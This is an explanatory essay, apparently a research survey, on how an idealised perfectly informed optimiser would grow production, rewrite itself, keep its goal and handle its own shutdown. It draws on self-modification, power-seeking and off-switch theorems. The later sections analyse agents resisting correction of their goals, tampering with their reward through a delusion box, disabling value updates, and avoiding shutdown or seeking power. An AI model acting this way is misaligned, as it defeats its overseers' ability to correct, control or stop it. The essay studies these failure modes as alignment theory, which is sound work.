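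In a footnote quoted in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei similarly predicts that real AI will keep getting smarter quickly but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect. Those other factors are the only limits left for the optimiser. Because it knows everything, it doesn't need experiments, failed prototypes or searches for ore, but it still has to move the ore and smelt it.

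*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast production could grow if decisions were no obstacle and AI could do the work people do, but there were no new technology or recursive self-improvement. Today an economy can't use many more factories than it has workers to staff. If factories could also make the workers, as robots and chips, output could go back into making more of everything. Using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

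These figures assume American production methods from 2017, and an optimiser would know better ones. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* examines how much better production methods could get, starting with the energy payback time, which is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can grow by at most a tenth per day, so it needs at least about seven days to double.

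Utility-scale silicon panels now take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades outdoors. In the analysis, a system made of thin plastic solar film that lasts one year, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line would take about ten days. With factories and supply-chain delays included, the energy system could double in 16 days at best. At that rate, growing from today's world power supply to panels on all the Earth's land would take about four and a half months, if nothing else ran short.

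Something other than solar panels would probably limit the speed of growth. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and may be slower to multiply. Refining copper also takes about a week, and a solar field finished at sunset produces no power until morning. An optimiser could choose a faster refining process if one exists, but it would still need at least the thermodynamic minimum energy to make the materials. The analysis can't rule out doubling times of several days with advanced nanotechnology.

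The start would be slower, because existing factories have to build the first new machines. In *How fast could robot production scale up*, Denain and Rivière point out that software can be copied almost instantly while every robot has to be manufactured, so production would lag even if robots became capable overnight. Binder expects the economy's overall output to take several years to double at first. An optimiser with better designs could presumably shorten that time, though nobody has estimated by how much.

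Rapid growth also can't continue forever. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, self-copying machines multiply exponentially only if they have plentiful inputs, can get rid of their waste, have room to spread and don't face heavy losses or outside restrictions. On a planet, waste heat becomes a problem because all energy use produces it. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) analyses how continued exponential growth in energy use would limit a planet's habitability. In space, distance slows growth. Machines spreading in all directions at nearly the speed of light would take about 2.6 years to double the volume they occupy once they had reached 10 light years out, and about 260 years once they had reached 1,000.

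People and other machines could also slow the optimiser down. Binder thinks regulation would delay an industrial explosion but that stopping it would be very hard, because a country that refused the robots would fall behind one that accepted them. A perfectly informed optimiser would know in advance how everyone would respond, or the exact odds of each response. It could skip negotiations that would fail and go straight to a country that would agree, but construction there would still take time.

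## What does it do when it can rewrite itself?

An optimiser that is part of its world will have some actions that change the optimiser itself. A robot with arms can reach its own circuits, and a program with access to its own files can edit its code. None of these actions can raise a score that is already as high as possible, but the optimiser may still rewrite itself. Many rewrites leave the score unchanged, and the rule "pick the highest-scoring option" doesn't settle which option to choose when several tie for the highest score.

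### Actions that name a successor

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, for example by moving a chess piece. The other selects the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that keeps selecting its current policy never modifies itself.

The names can be computer programs, which an interpreter turns into policies. (Some policies must go without a name, because a policy has to specify a response to every possible sequence of names, and so there are always more policies than names. Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.)

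Self-modification here includes accidents, such as a Mars rover running into a rock and damaging its computer, which changes how it chooses later actions. Learning doesn't count, because a program that adjusts its behaviour to what it observes is still following one rule that maps histories to actions. The model also lets the agent make any change to itself at any time, which no real machine could do. Everitt and colleagues accept this exaggeration because a less capable agent has fewer chances to modify itself, so if an agent with every opportunity doesn't harm itself, a weaker one won't either.

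In another version of the model, the agent's action specifies a new utility function, and the agent then does whatever is best by that function. This hardly restricts which policies the agent can adopt, because for any policy there is a utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent with that function does best by following the policy.

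Two assumptions are very important later. The utility function scores what happens in the world, not which programs the agent has run, and the world responds to the agent's worldly actions, not its programs. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1 and is discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so the total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

What the agent does to itself depends on how it calculates the value of the future. Let $u$ and $\pi$ be its present utility function and policy, let $u'$ and $\pi'$ be the ones its action would install, and let $h'$ be the history after the action and the world's response. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for the value of an action:

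$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u'(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}_{\text{hedonistic}}(h')\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}_{\text{ignorant}}(h')\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(h') + \gamma V^{\pi'}_{\text{realistic}}(h')\big]$$

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts that the modified policy will choose its later actions.

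Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, good play earns half a unit per step on average, and a program whose utility does not depend on chess earns nothing. The agent can make one last good move while it types the command.

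| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of installing "always 1" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps its goal |

The realistic agent's figures are the true ones, if you care about chess.

According to the theorem about hedonistic agents, if the agent can install the function "always 1", doing so is optimal after every history, whatever the agent does in the world meanwhile, because this policy gets $1/(1-\gamma)$, the maximum possible. Everitt and colleagues add that the result is the same if the agent correctly predicts how its new policy will behave. Its mistake is to use the new function to score that behaviour.

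If the utility function and all the available policies ignore past modifications, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in what they install at one particular step. The agent is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself, and might install something terrible or wreck its own circuits. Agents that treat themselves as outside their world, such as AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, typically have this fault. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is running the player. AIXI assumes that nothing in the world will overwrite its policy.

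The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function do not depend on modifications, and that its first policy is optimal by the realistic formula. Under these assumptions, the policy in use at any later step acts as well, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have.

The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the current policy chooses the best available action, but that action installs a successor that would choose badly after some possible response from the environment. Installing the original policy instead would have avoided that loss and done no worse after any other response, so the action wasn't the best available. Every successor must therefore choose well too.

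This guarantee covers only the events that the agent's own choices lead to, so the agent may program its successor to do something absurd in a situation that will never arise. This otherwise small gap in the guarantee is very large for a perfectly informed optimiser.

### An agent that never changes

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proved the stronger-sounding result that an agent never changes its policy if it requires a strict gain to do so. His proof assumes a constant discount rate and a world that can neither read nor alter the agent's program.

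Suppose, for contradiction, that after some history the agent could do strictly better by taking an action $a$ and installing another policy than by taking any action and keeping its own policy. Then installing the other policy is also strictly better than keeping its own when the agent takes $a$ in both cases. Each possible response from the world to $a$ has the same probability in both cases, so the other policy must do strictly better after at least one response. But the agent's own policy picks the best combination of action and successor after every history, including the one that ends with that response, so no other policy can do better there.

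Under the rule about strict gains, the agent stays the same whenever there is a tie. Hibbard thought this reasonable, asking "why go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement?" Everitt and colleagues wanted a result that didn't rely on the rule, partly because even an ignorant agent would leave itself unchanged under it. They let the agent break ties in any way, and proved that any changes it makes to itself are harmless, which is a weaker result than proving that it makes none.

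Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) restates the proposition for agents with unlimited resources. This is the closest published result to the case of the perfectly informed optimiser. Hibbard argues that an agent that is still learning can correct its own predictions, although the proposition seems to imply that it never would. The agent can't judge a better model of the world by using its present model to look ahead, so it has to compare both models with what has already happened. That comparison is part of how the agent works, not an action it chooses. The perfectly informed optimiser has no predictions to correct, so it doesn't face this problem.

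### Left, right, right

How often do rewrites tie? Everitt and colleagues prove a lemma that gives the answer. The worldly actions of a program and its chain of successors amount, as before, to a single ordinary policy, $\check{\pi}$, and

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{realistic}} = V^{\check{\pi}}$$

If two programs would do the same things in the world, they have the same value, even if they work differently inside. Even more programs tie for an optimiser that knows the outcome of every plan, because they only need to act the same way in the one sequence of events that will actually happen.

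A robot in a small maze has three moves left. A prize worth 10 lies at the end of left, right, right, and every other route ends at a wall. The robot has a lamp that could be on or off after each move, but the optimiser knows it will stay off. A policy has to choose left or right in each of seven situations: one before the first move, two before the second and four before the third. There are therefore $2^7 = 128$ policies. Only three of the situations will occur, and the choices in the other four don't affect the result, so 16 of the 128 policies collect the prize. In the ten-step toy world described earlier, which had $2^{1023}$ policies, if only one sequence of moves were best, $2^{1013}$ policies would tie for best. Each of these policies can be written as a program in infinitely many ways.

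One of the programs tied at 10 is the optimiser itself, a planner that works out every consequence before each move. Another has three lines: go left, go right, go right.

| Program installed for the last three moves | Score if thinking is free | Score if examining a plan costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that examines all eight plans | 10 | 9.992 |
| Improved planner that examines only two | 10 | 9.998 |
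| Script: left, right, right | 10 | 10 |
| Script: left, right, left | 0 | 0 |

When computation is unlimited, a program gains nothing by thinking less, so the tie-breaking rule alone decides which program survives. Under Hibbard's rule, the planner survives. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies agents modelled on AIXI, including versions that know their world completely, and these agents break ties in dictionary order. If the robot did the same, which program survived would depend on how the programs were spelled.

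Breaking ties at random tends to destroy the planner eventually, at least in a longer run than three moves. A planner can install a script, but a script with no line for installing anything never changes again. If a planner has a 1 per cent chance of choosing such a script at each step, the chance that it is still planning after 500 steps is less than 1 per cent. It would have lost nothing by its own standards. (This is an inference from the theorems. Neither Hibbard nor Everitt and colleagues discuss it.)

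If thinking carries any penalty at all, the script is strictly better than the planner. The planner in the table could gain 0.006 by rewriting itself into a more efficient planner, or 0.008 by rewriting itself into a script that doesn't plan. The 0.008 is the entire penalty for thinking, so no further rewrite can save anything. Rewriting therefore ends after one round, leaving a script that is simpler than the planner but no smarter, and that can't rewrite anything.

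Writing the script has to use up less than the thinking it saves would, so if it used up 0.01 the planner would stay. Also, once a program's energy use affects the world, the world responds to the program itself as well as to its worldly actions, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the theorems. The optimiser can still compare the options, as in the table, but it can't rely on the lemma. Everitt and colleagues allow that such rewrites can be worth making, for example if they save computing time and leave behaviour essentially the same, which is one reason they don't simply penalise all self-modification.

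Any real machine should keep its planner, because something might go wrong. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the maze isn't as the robot believes, and that the planner would then still find the prize while the script would hit a wall. Keeping the planner raises the expected reward by 0.01, which is more than the reward lost to thinking. The planner is worth keeping whenever the chance of a surprise exceeds 0.08 per cent. Only an optimiser that is almost never wrong has a reason to replace itself with a script, and a perfectly informed optimiser meets that condition because it is never wrong.

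Much less is known about agents that have unlimited computation but still have to learn. One such agent, reflective AIXI, can treat agents as powerful as itself as part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, but they say it is unclear how it treats recursive self-improvement, because its computation is unbounded, and leave this as a research question.

### Worlds that need a table

If the optimiser knows only the probabilities of events, a script isn't enough. Like a distant probe, it needs a rule for responding to events as they happen.

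Suppose the lamp in the maze now comes on with probability one half after the first move. If it stays off, the path to the prize is left, right, right, as before. If it comes on, the path is left, right, left. Any fixed list of moves finds the prize at most half the time, so its expected score is at most 5. A short table scores 10 by going left, then right, then left if the lamp came on or right if it stayed off. The planner also scores 10, so it matches the table and beats any fixed list.

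The table is still not intelligent in any ordinary sense. The optimiser did all the thinking before the first move, and the robot now only has to look at a lamp and read off an entry. The optimiser can produce such a table for any finite world because its optimal policy already specifies what to do after every history. The robot still needs at least the sensor that detects the lamp, whereas with the three-line script it could lose its cameras without any effect on its score. Hibbard makes a related point about agents that learn, which no longer need further observations to predict what will happen once they have an accurate model of a deterministic world.

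If every response matters, the table for the ten-step toy world has 1,023 entries, and one for 100 steps has about $10^{30}$. The planner that generates these entries might fit on a page. So if the optimiser has to save storage but not computation, it has a reason to keep the planner and stay as it is. Usually something between a full table and a planner would do, because most responses don't change the best action and a compact rule, like a thermostat's, can ignore them.

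A machine with limited computation has another reason to keep a planner. It can't work out the whole table beforehand, so it has to postpone most of its thinking until it sees which situations arise. It can also make mistakes about its own rewrites, so these theorems don't apply to it.

### When the world can read the program

In all these examples, the robot's way of deciding affects the world only through its actions. If other agents can inspect the robot's code, two programs that behave identically may get different results.

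*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, by Ring and Laurent Orseau, considers worlds that can read an agent's description, and introduces a test called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get a larger reward than any other choice would bring, but only by making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts, and if it has misjudged the offer, it does very badly because it can no longer act. The perfectly informed optimiser never misjudges the offer, so it accepts exactly when the offer is genuine.

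For instance, suppose a passer-by will give the robot in the maze a prize worth 12 if its memory is blank. A planner that stands still gets nothing, although from the outside it looks just like a robot with a blank memory. The optimiser therefore wipes its memory and gets 12 instead of 10. Hibbard's proposition rules out such a strict gain from self-modification only by assuming that the world can't read the program. The gain doesn't start a loop, though, because the optimiser considered wiping its memory at the beginning, along with its other options, and afterwards nothing is left to carry out another rewrite.

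Hibbard discusses a less drastic example, the game of matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. An opponent who can predict a deterministic player wins every time, but no opponent can expect to win more than half the time against a player who chooses at random. An optimiser whose opponent can read its code would therefore raise its expected score from 0 to one half by installing a source of random numbers. Hibbard also cites a world constructed by Orseau and Ring in which every deterministic reward-seeking agent gets no reward, while an agent that picks at random from $n$ actions can expect $1/n$.

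Hibbard's experiments with the game produced something like a runaway process. His players used lookup tables to learn to predict each other, and a player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player ended up with all the resources and the other could never recover. More frequent random choices could make the contest stable. But these players were limited, so a bigger table improved their predictions.

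### Why it keeps its goal

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be met if the system's future versions pursue it too. The theorem about realistic agents is a formal version of his argument. If the robot in the maze gave itself the goal of standing still, its successor would miss the prize. Under its present goal, that outcome scores 0, compared with 10 for carrying on.

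The optimiser protects the result rather than its goal. It could install a utility function that rewards only going left, right, right, and the robot would still collect the prize. The three-line script has no utility function at all. In a world where everything is known in advance, the optimiser can discard its goal without loss once it has a plan. A successor needs the goal only if it will have to make decisions that its predecessor hasn't already made. Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest for systems with limited knowledge or computation, which includes every system anyone could build.

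The optimiser would also give up its goal in exchange for something worth more under that goal. If an inspector pays 12 to robots that have adopted a different goal, and the robot can keep that payment whatever it does next, the robot does better under its original goal by adopting the new one than by collecting the prize.

Designers don't always want an agent to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specified the goal wrongly and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, because the correction makes things worse as judged by its present goal. A perfectly informed optimiser would know exactly what the designers had meant, but that wouldn't help them, because its utility function scores outcomes by the goal they wrote.

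The protection can also fail because of how the designers built the agent. The hedonistic formula removes it by letting the new goal judge the change, and the ignorant formula by overlooking the change in behaviour. A subtler error is to define the goal in terms of what the agent receives. Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that the agent can program to alter its own inputs, including its reward. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it would get without using it, when the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth more than $P$, and leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, so a reward-seeking agent will use it once

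$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent needs to be two-thirds sure that it has a box before it will try to use one. A perfectly informed agent knows whether it has a box, so it will use one whenever honest work would earn less than the maximum. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule this out, because the utility function stays the same and only its input changes. Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An optimiser whose utility function scores the state of the world already meets that condition, so it gains nothing from a false reading.

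Another error is to give an agent a goal that changes over time but have it judge its plans by its current goal. Suppose a city's planning system is meant to serve whatever residents say they want in the latest annual survey, and this year they want parks. If the system scores the next ten years by this year's survey, it will count any future switch to housing as a loss, and its best plan may include disabling the survey update. Hibbard identifies this inconsistency in one possible design for an agent that learns human values, and Everitt and colleagues also warn of it.

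The designers can avoid the problem by making the updating part of the goal. Hibbard discusses a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent weights each of several candidate utility functions by its probability given the evidence so far. An agent that is 70 per cent sure that people want parks and 30 per cent sure that they want housing scores a plan as 0.7 times its value for parks plus 0.3 times its value for housing. The weights change as evidence comes in, but Hibbard notes that the weighted sum is a single utility function that never changes, so the agent has no reason to interfere with its own learning. For a perfectly informed optimiser, the weights would be 1 and 0 from the start.

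If the goal follows what people want as their wishes change, the agent can also score well by making people easier to please. Hibbard's own design tries to prevent this by scoring the results of each past action twice, once using the values people held before the action and once using the values they held afterwards. If the action raised the score by changing people's values, the design counts it as worth nothing.

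## When does it keep itself running, and when does it let itself end?

An optimiser that can replace itself with a script can also switch itself off and leave nothing in its place. Termination means that it permanently stops choosing actions. The optimiser scores this option like any other, by how the world turns out afterwards. Its own existence affects the score only if its utility function depends on that existence directly or on something else that it affects.

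### What ending is worth

Let $V_{\text{on}}$ be the highest expected utility the optimiser can reach by staying on, and $V_{\text{off}}$ the expected utility of the world's future if it ends now. It stays on if $V_{\text{on}}$ is higher, ends if $V_{\text{off}}$ is higher, and can do either if they are equal.

Suppose a machine looks after a vault of 1,000 seed samples, and its utility is the number still alive in a hundred years.

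| The vault | Samples alive if the machine stays on | Samples alive if it ends now | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooling pump needs repairs every year | 1,000 | 200 | Stays on |
| Permafrost keeps the seeds cold | 1,000 | 1,000 | Could do either |
| The machine's own heat slowly thaws the permafrost | 900 | 1,000 | Ends |

The third row also assumes that the machine can't move to the next valley, where its heat does no harm. If it could, it would again save all 1,000 samples and could either keep running or end. Ending is strictly best only if every way of staying on makes the result worse, either because the machine uses electricity or metal or because of how others respond. In the Simpleton Gambit, for example, an agent is offered a prize for making itself unable to act. If staying on uses up nothing of value and nobody reacts to it, ending is never strictly better, because a machine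 that is on can stay idle and get the same result as one that is off.

The tie in the second row holds only if the optimiser knows that nothing will happen that it could usefully respond to. If there is one chance in a thousand that a landslide will expose the vault, and the machine could then save 500 samples, staying on is worth half a sample on average. Real machines always face chances like that, so one with this goal would nearly always have some small reason to stay on.

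Some goals are never secure, such as maximising the number of samples collected, which would give the machine a reason to keep running as long as there were seeds left to find. Ring and Orseau discuss an agent at the other extreme, which can reach its goal only once, for at most 1 unit of utility. After that, no action can change its score, so ending is as good as any other action.

### Does a successor count as survival?

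Suppose the machine at the vault builds a second machine with the same goal, hands over control and melts itself down. Whether we call this death or an upgrade makes no difference to the score. If the second machine repairs the pump just as well, all 1,000 samples survive and the optimiser is indifferent. If the second machine also gives off less heat, the first has a reason to hand over. If the second machine instead had a different goal and neglected the pump, only 200 samples would survive, the same number as if the first had melted itself down without a replacement.

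This is because the utility function counts seeds, not machines. By contrast, Ring and Orseau define a "survival agent" that gets 1 unit of utility at each step if its program is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. It would get no utility from a successor with the same goal and a better memory, or even from a copy with a spelling mistake corrected in a comment. Such an agent could be extremely capable and would still never improve its own program.

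In their model, the world can overwrite the agent's program as well as read it. Orseau and Ring had earlier studied worlds that could only read it. A survival agent that is still learning may give up exploring. For example, it may suspect that a certain action makes the world delete its program for one step and then restore it. Once the agent thinks this likely enough, it never tries that action again, so it never finds out if the world has changed. The perfectly informed version knows which actions are dangerous and can use all the others.

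Designers could produce something like a survival agent without meaning to. A reward-seeking agent can program the delusion box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It then can't gain any more reward, but it can lose reward if something turns it into a "simpleton" that leaves the box showing 0. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its program is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that knows its environment completely, in a special case where the only possible programs are the original and the simpleton, and they expect it to hold more widely.

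The other agents are harder to classify. A goal-seeking agent may first try to make itself safe before using the box, which it could do by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. A knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box, which can't tell it anything new. It also protects its program, but only because it needs the program to keep learning. So survival can be the whole goal, a means to the goal or irrelevant to it, depending on what the designers wrote.

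### How a constant can change the answer

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses when an agent that knows its environment would seek its own death. The agent, AIμ, is the version of AIXI that has the environment's true rules $\mu$ from the start, so it closely resembles the perfectly informed optimiser.

They model death as the absence of a next observation. Normally the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next add up to 1. AIXI's mathematics allows them to add up to less, because some of the programs that AIXI considers as possible worlds run forever without producing their next output. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of dying at that step:

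$$L_{\mu}(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action and $e$ is a possible observation with its reward. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3 per cent chance of dying. A policy chooses each action in response to the latest observation, so if no observation arrives there are no more actions.

A dead agent collects no more rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent therefore values death exactly as it would value entering an inescapable state with a reward of 0 at every step. The designers don't have to program this zero reward, and it stays at zero when they change the other rewards.

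Suppose an agent has ten steps left and can choose between a good job, a dull job and immediate death.

| Reward per step | Good job | Dull job | Death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for the good job, 0.4 for the dull one | 7 | 4 | 0 | Good job |
| The same rewards lowered by 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Good job |
| The same rewards lowered by 1 | −3 | −6 | 0 | Death |

The good job scores 3 more than the dull one in every row. In the second row, an agent that could get only the dull job would prefer to die, and in the last row death scores higher than both jobs.

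Martin and colleagues prove both halves of the pattern. If no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. (They leave out situations in which every action is worth 0, because the agent then has no interesting choice to make.)

Adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference, but here it does because the value of death stays the same. If the designers had included an explicit death-state and lowered its reward by 1 too, death would be worth −10 in the last row and the agent would take the good job.

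An optimiser that scores complete histories of the world doesn't have this problem. Adding 5 to the score of every history raises $V_{\text{on}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$ by 5 each, so the choice stays the same. The problem arises when utility is summed only over the steps in which the agent runs, because running longer then adds more copies of the constant. Whoever designs such an agent is choosing what value it gives to a world where it no longer runs, whether or not they realise it.

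Martin and colleagues suggest that giving an agent negative rewards could help prevent an intelligence explosion. The agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, and so would not go on improving itself. They compare this to a tripwire, but it needs no explicit rule that a clever agent might get round. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to end itself. A perfectly informed optimiser with such rewards would end itself as soon as it could, so it would be of little use. If it had no easy way to end itself, its best plan might be to provoke people into destroying it.

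AIμ always knows its real risk of dying, but AIXI has to learn about its world and can badly misjudge that risk. Suppose AIXI starts by giving equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one of them has a 10 per cent chance of killing the agent at every step. Each time the agent survives, the weight of the dangerous world relative to the safe one falls by a tenth. After 50 steps AIXI favours the safe world by about 194 to 1, even if it is in the dangerous one and has been extraordinarily lucky, because only its own death could have corrected it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero in the long run, at least for the actions it actually takes. If it never jumps off a cliff, it can go on believing that the jump would kill it.

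### One off-state and three alternatives

You have to know an optimiser's utility function to say whether it would let itself end. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what you can say without knowing it. The world in their model has finitely many states, each with a reward. The agent knows how its actions lead from one state to another, and it follows an optimal policy. The only thing missing is an outside observer's knowledge of the rewards.

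In a simple example, a machine can either switch itself off permanently or enter a hall with three doors, each leading to a room where it will stay forever. It maximises its average reward over an endless run, so only the state it ends up in matters. If you have no idea which of the four end states has the highest reward, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the machine does best by staying on is three in four. With 999 doors, it would be 99.9 per cent.

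Turner and colleagues count goals instead of assuming that they are equally likely. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. The off-state gets the 9 in six of them, and the machine stays on in the other 18. The same ratio can be found without listing the assignments. If off is best, swapping its reward with door A's makes A best. The same works for B and C, so for every goal that favours switching off there are three that favour staying on.

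Their general theorems use the same kind of swap for larger worlds. Suppose you could turn one set of options into part of a larger set by swapping the labels on some states. Then the larger set is optimal for at least as many of the possible reward assignments as the smaller one. "Most" here means only "at least as many", which can be much weaker than the three to one in the example. It follows that agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. They can't leave the off-state once they enter it, so they tend to avoid it altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards to the states make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of these assignments are nothing like the game's real scoring.

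The "power" in the title is the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of how well an agent could do from a given state $s$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front stops power from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off-state has a power of 1/2, because the agent must take whatever reward is there. The hall has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three such numbers. In this sense, staying on is a way of seeking power.

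Turner and colleagues conclude that a misbehaving agent of this kind would generally stop its designers from switching it off if it physically could. They conjecture that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

The optimiser has one utility function, so it doesn't average over goals. The three-in-four figure reflects the observer's uncertainty about that function, and it also depends on how the observer divides up the world. At the seed vault, the rest of the world keeps changing after the machine is switched off, and the machine can choose what state to leave the vault in. Suppose it can arrange the world in any of three ways and then either stay on or end. That gives six final states, and the machine is off in three of them, so by the same count ending is best for half of the goals instead of a quarter.

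### Objections to counting goals

The philosopher David Thorstad uses a similar point against the theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He replaces the single off-state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If there are nine ways of counting sheep and three rooms behind doors, the best of the twelve places is in Dreamland three times out of four, so most goals would favour going there.

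Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. They can accept that most machines would go to Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by adding Dreamland to the machine's options. Or they can reply that a sophisticated machine would see that nine ways of counting sheep are hardly different from being off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it means defenders can no longer predict behaviour by counting states.

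He also questions whether the permutations are relevant to any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of permutations in which he prefers crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. A machine that learned its values from reasonably good training might be just as unlikely to have ended up with a permuted version of them.

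Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that their count is a reasonable guide only in the absence of other information, and that we have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far a machine's goal is likely to miss what its designers intended, which the theorem doesn't address.

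Thorstad's remaining objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. An agent could seek power in the theorem's sense to help people or save the whales, he says, and even if it wants to keep its options open, it may not want to do so whatever the consequences. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

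In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest claim. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so only one future is open to it, though that future may involve chance. If it had survived, it could have produced the same future by doing nothing, and usually could have produced many others as well. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely than not to choose the larger set of possibilities. Unlike Turner's proof, this one doesn't assume that utility is a sum of rewards.

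He also proves a stronger result. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, almost every possible agent strictly prefers it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney thinks that survival typically meets this condition. For an optimiser that knows the outcome of every plan, however, it never does. If the machine knows that one particular outcome will follow its death, no plan can make that outcome more certain than it already is, so the set of possibilities doesn't extend in that direction. If that outcome is also the one the machine likes best, as with the seeds in the permafrost, it gains nothing by surviving. (This is an inference from Tarsney's definitions.)

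Tarsney accepts that his results may not predict much. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and he shows that these choices often can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goal. He expects the results to be more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Other work extends the theorem to less idealised machines. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that it holds for a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect towards different goals, and Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that agents with learned goals are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward, which matters a lot for applying the theorem to real AI but not for the perfectly informed optimiser.

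### The off-switch game

Suppose a person can switch the machine off, and the machine's goal is whatever that person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that such a machine can have a reason not to disable the switch, but only if it is unsure what the person wants.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately, which bypasses the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by announcing what it intends to do and letting the person allow it or press the switch. The action is worth $U$ to the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information, in which nature picks $U$ and only the person sees it.

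Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts immediately, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a perfectly rational person, the person allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than for acting immediately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They point out that the same reasoning underlies the theorem that free information never hurts. The robot learns from the person's decision whether $U$ is positive or negative, and the 4 is the value of that information.

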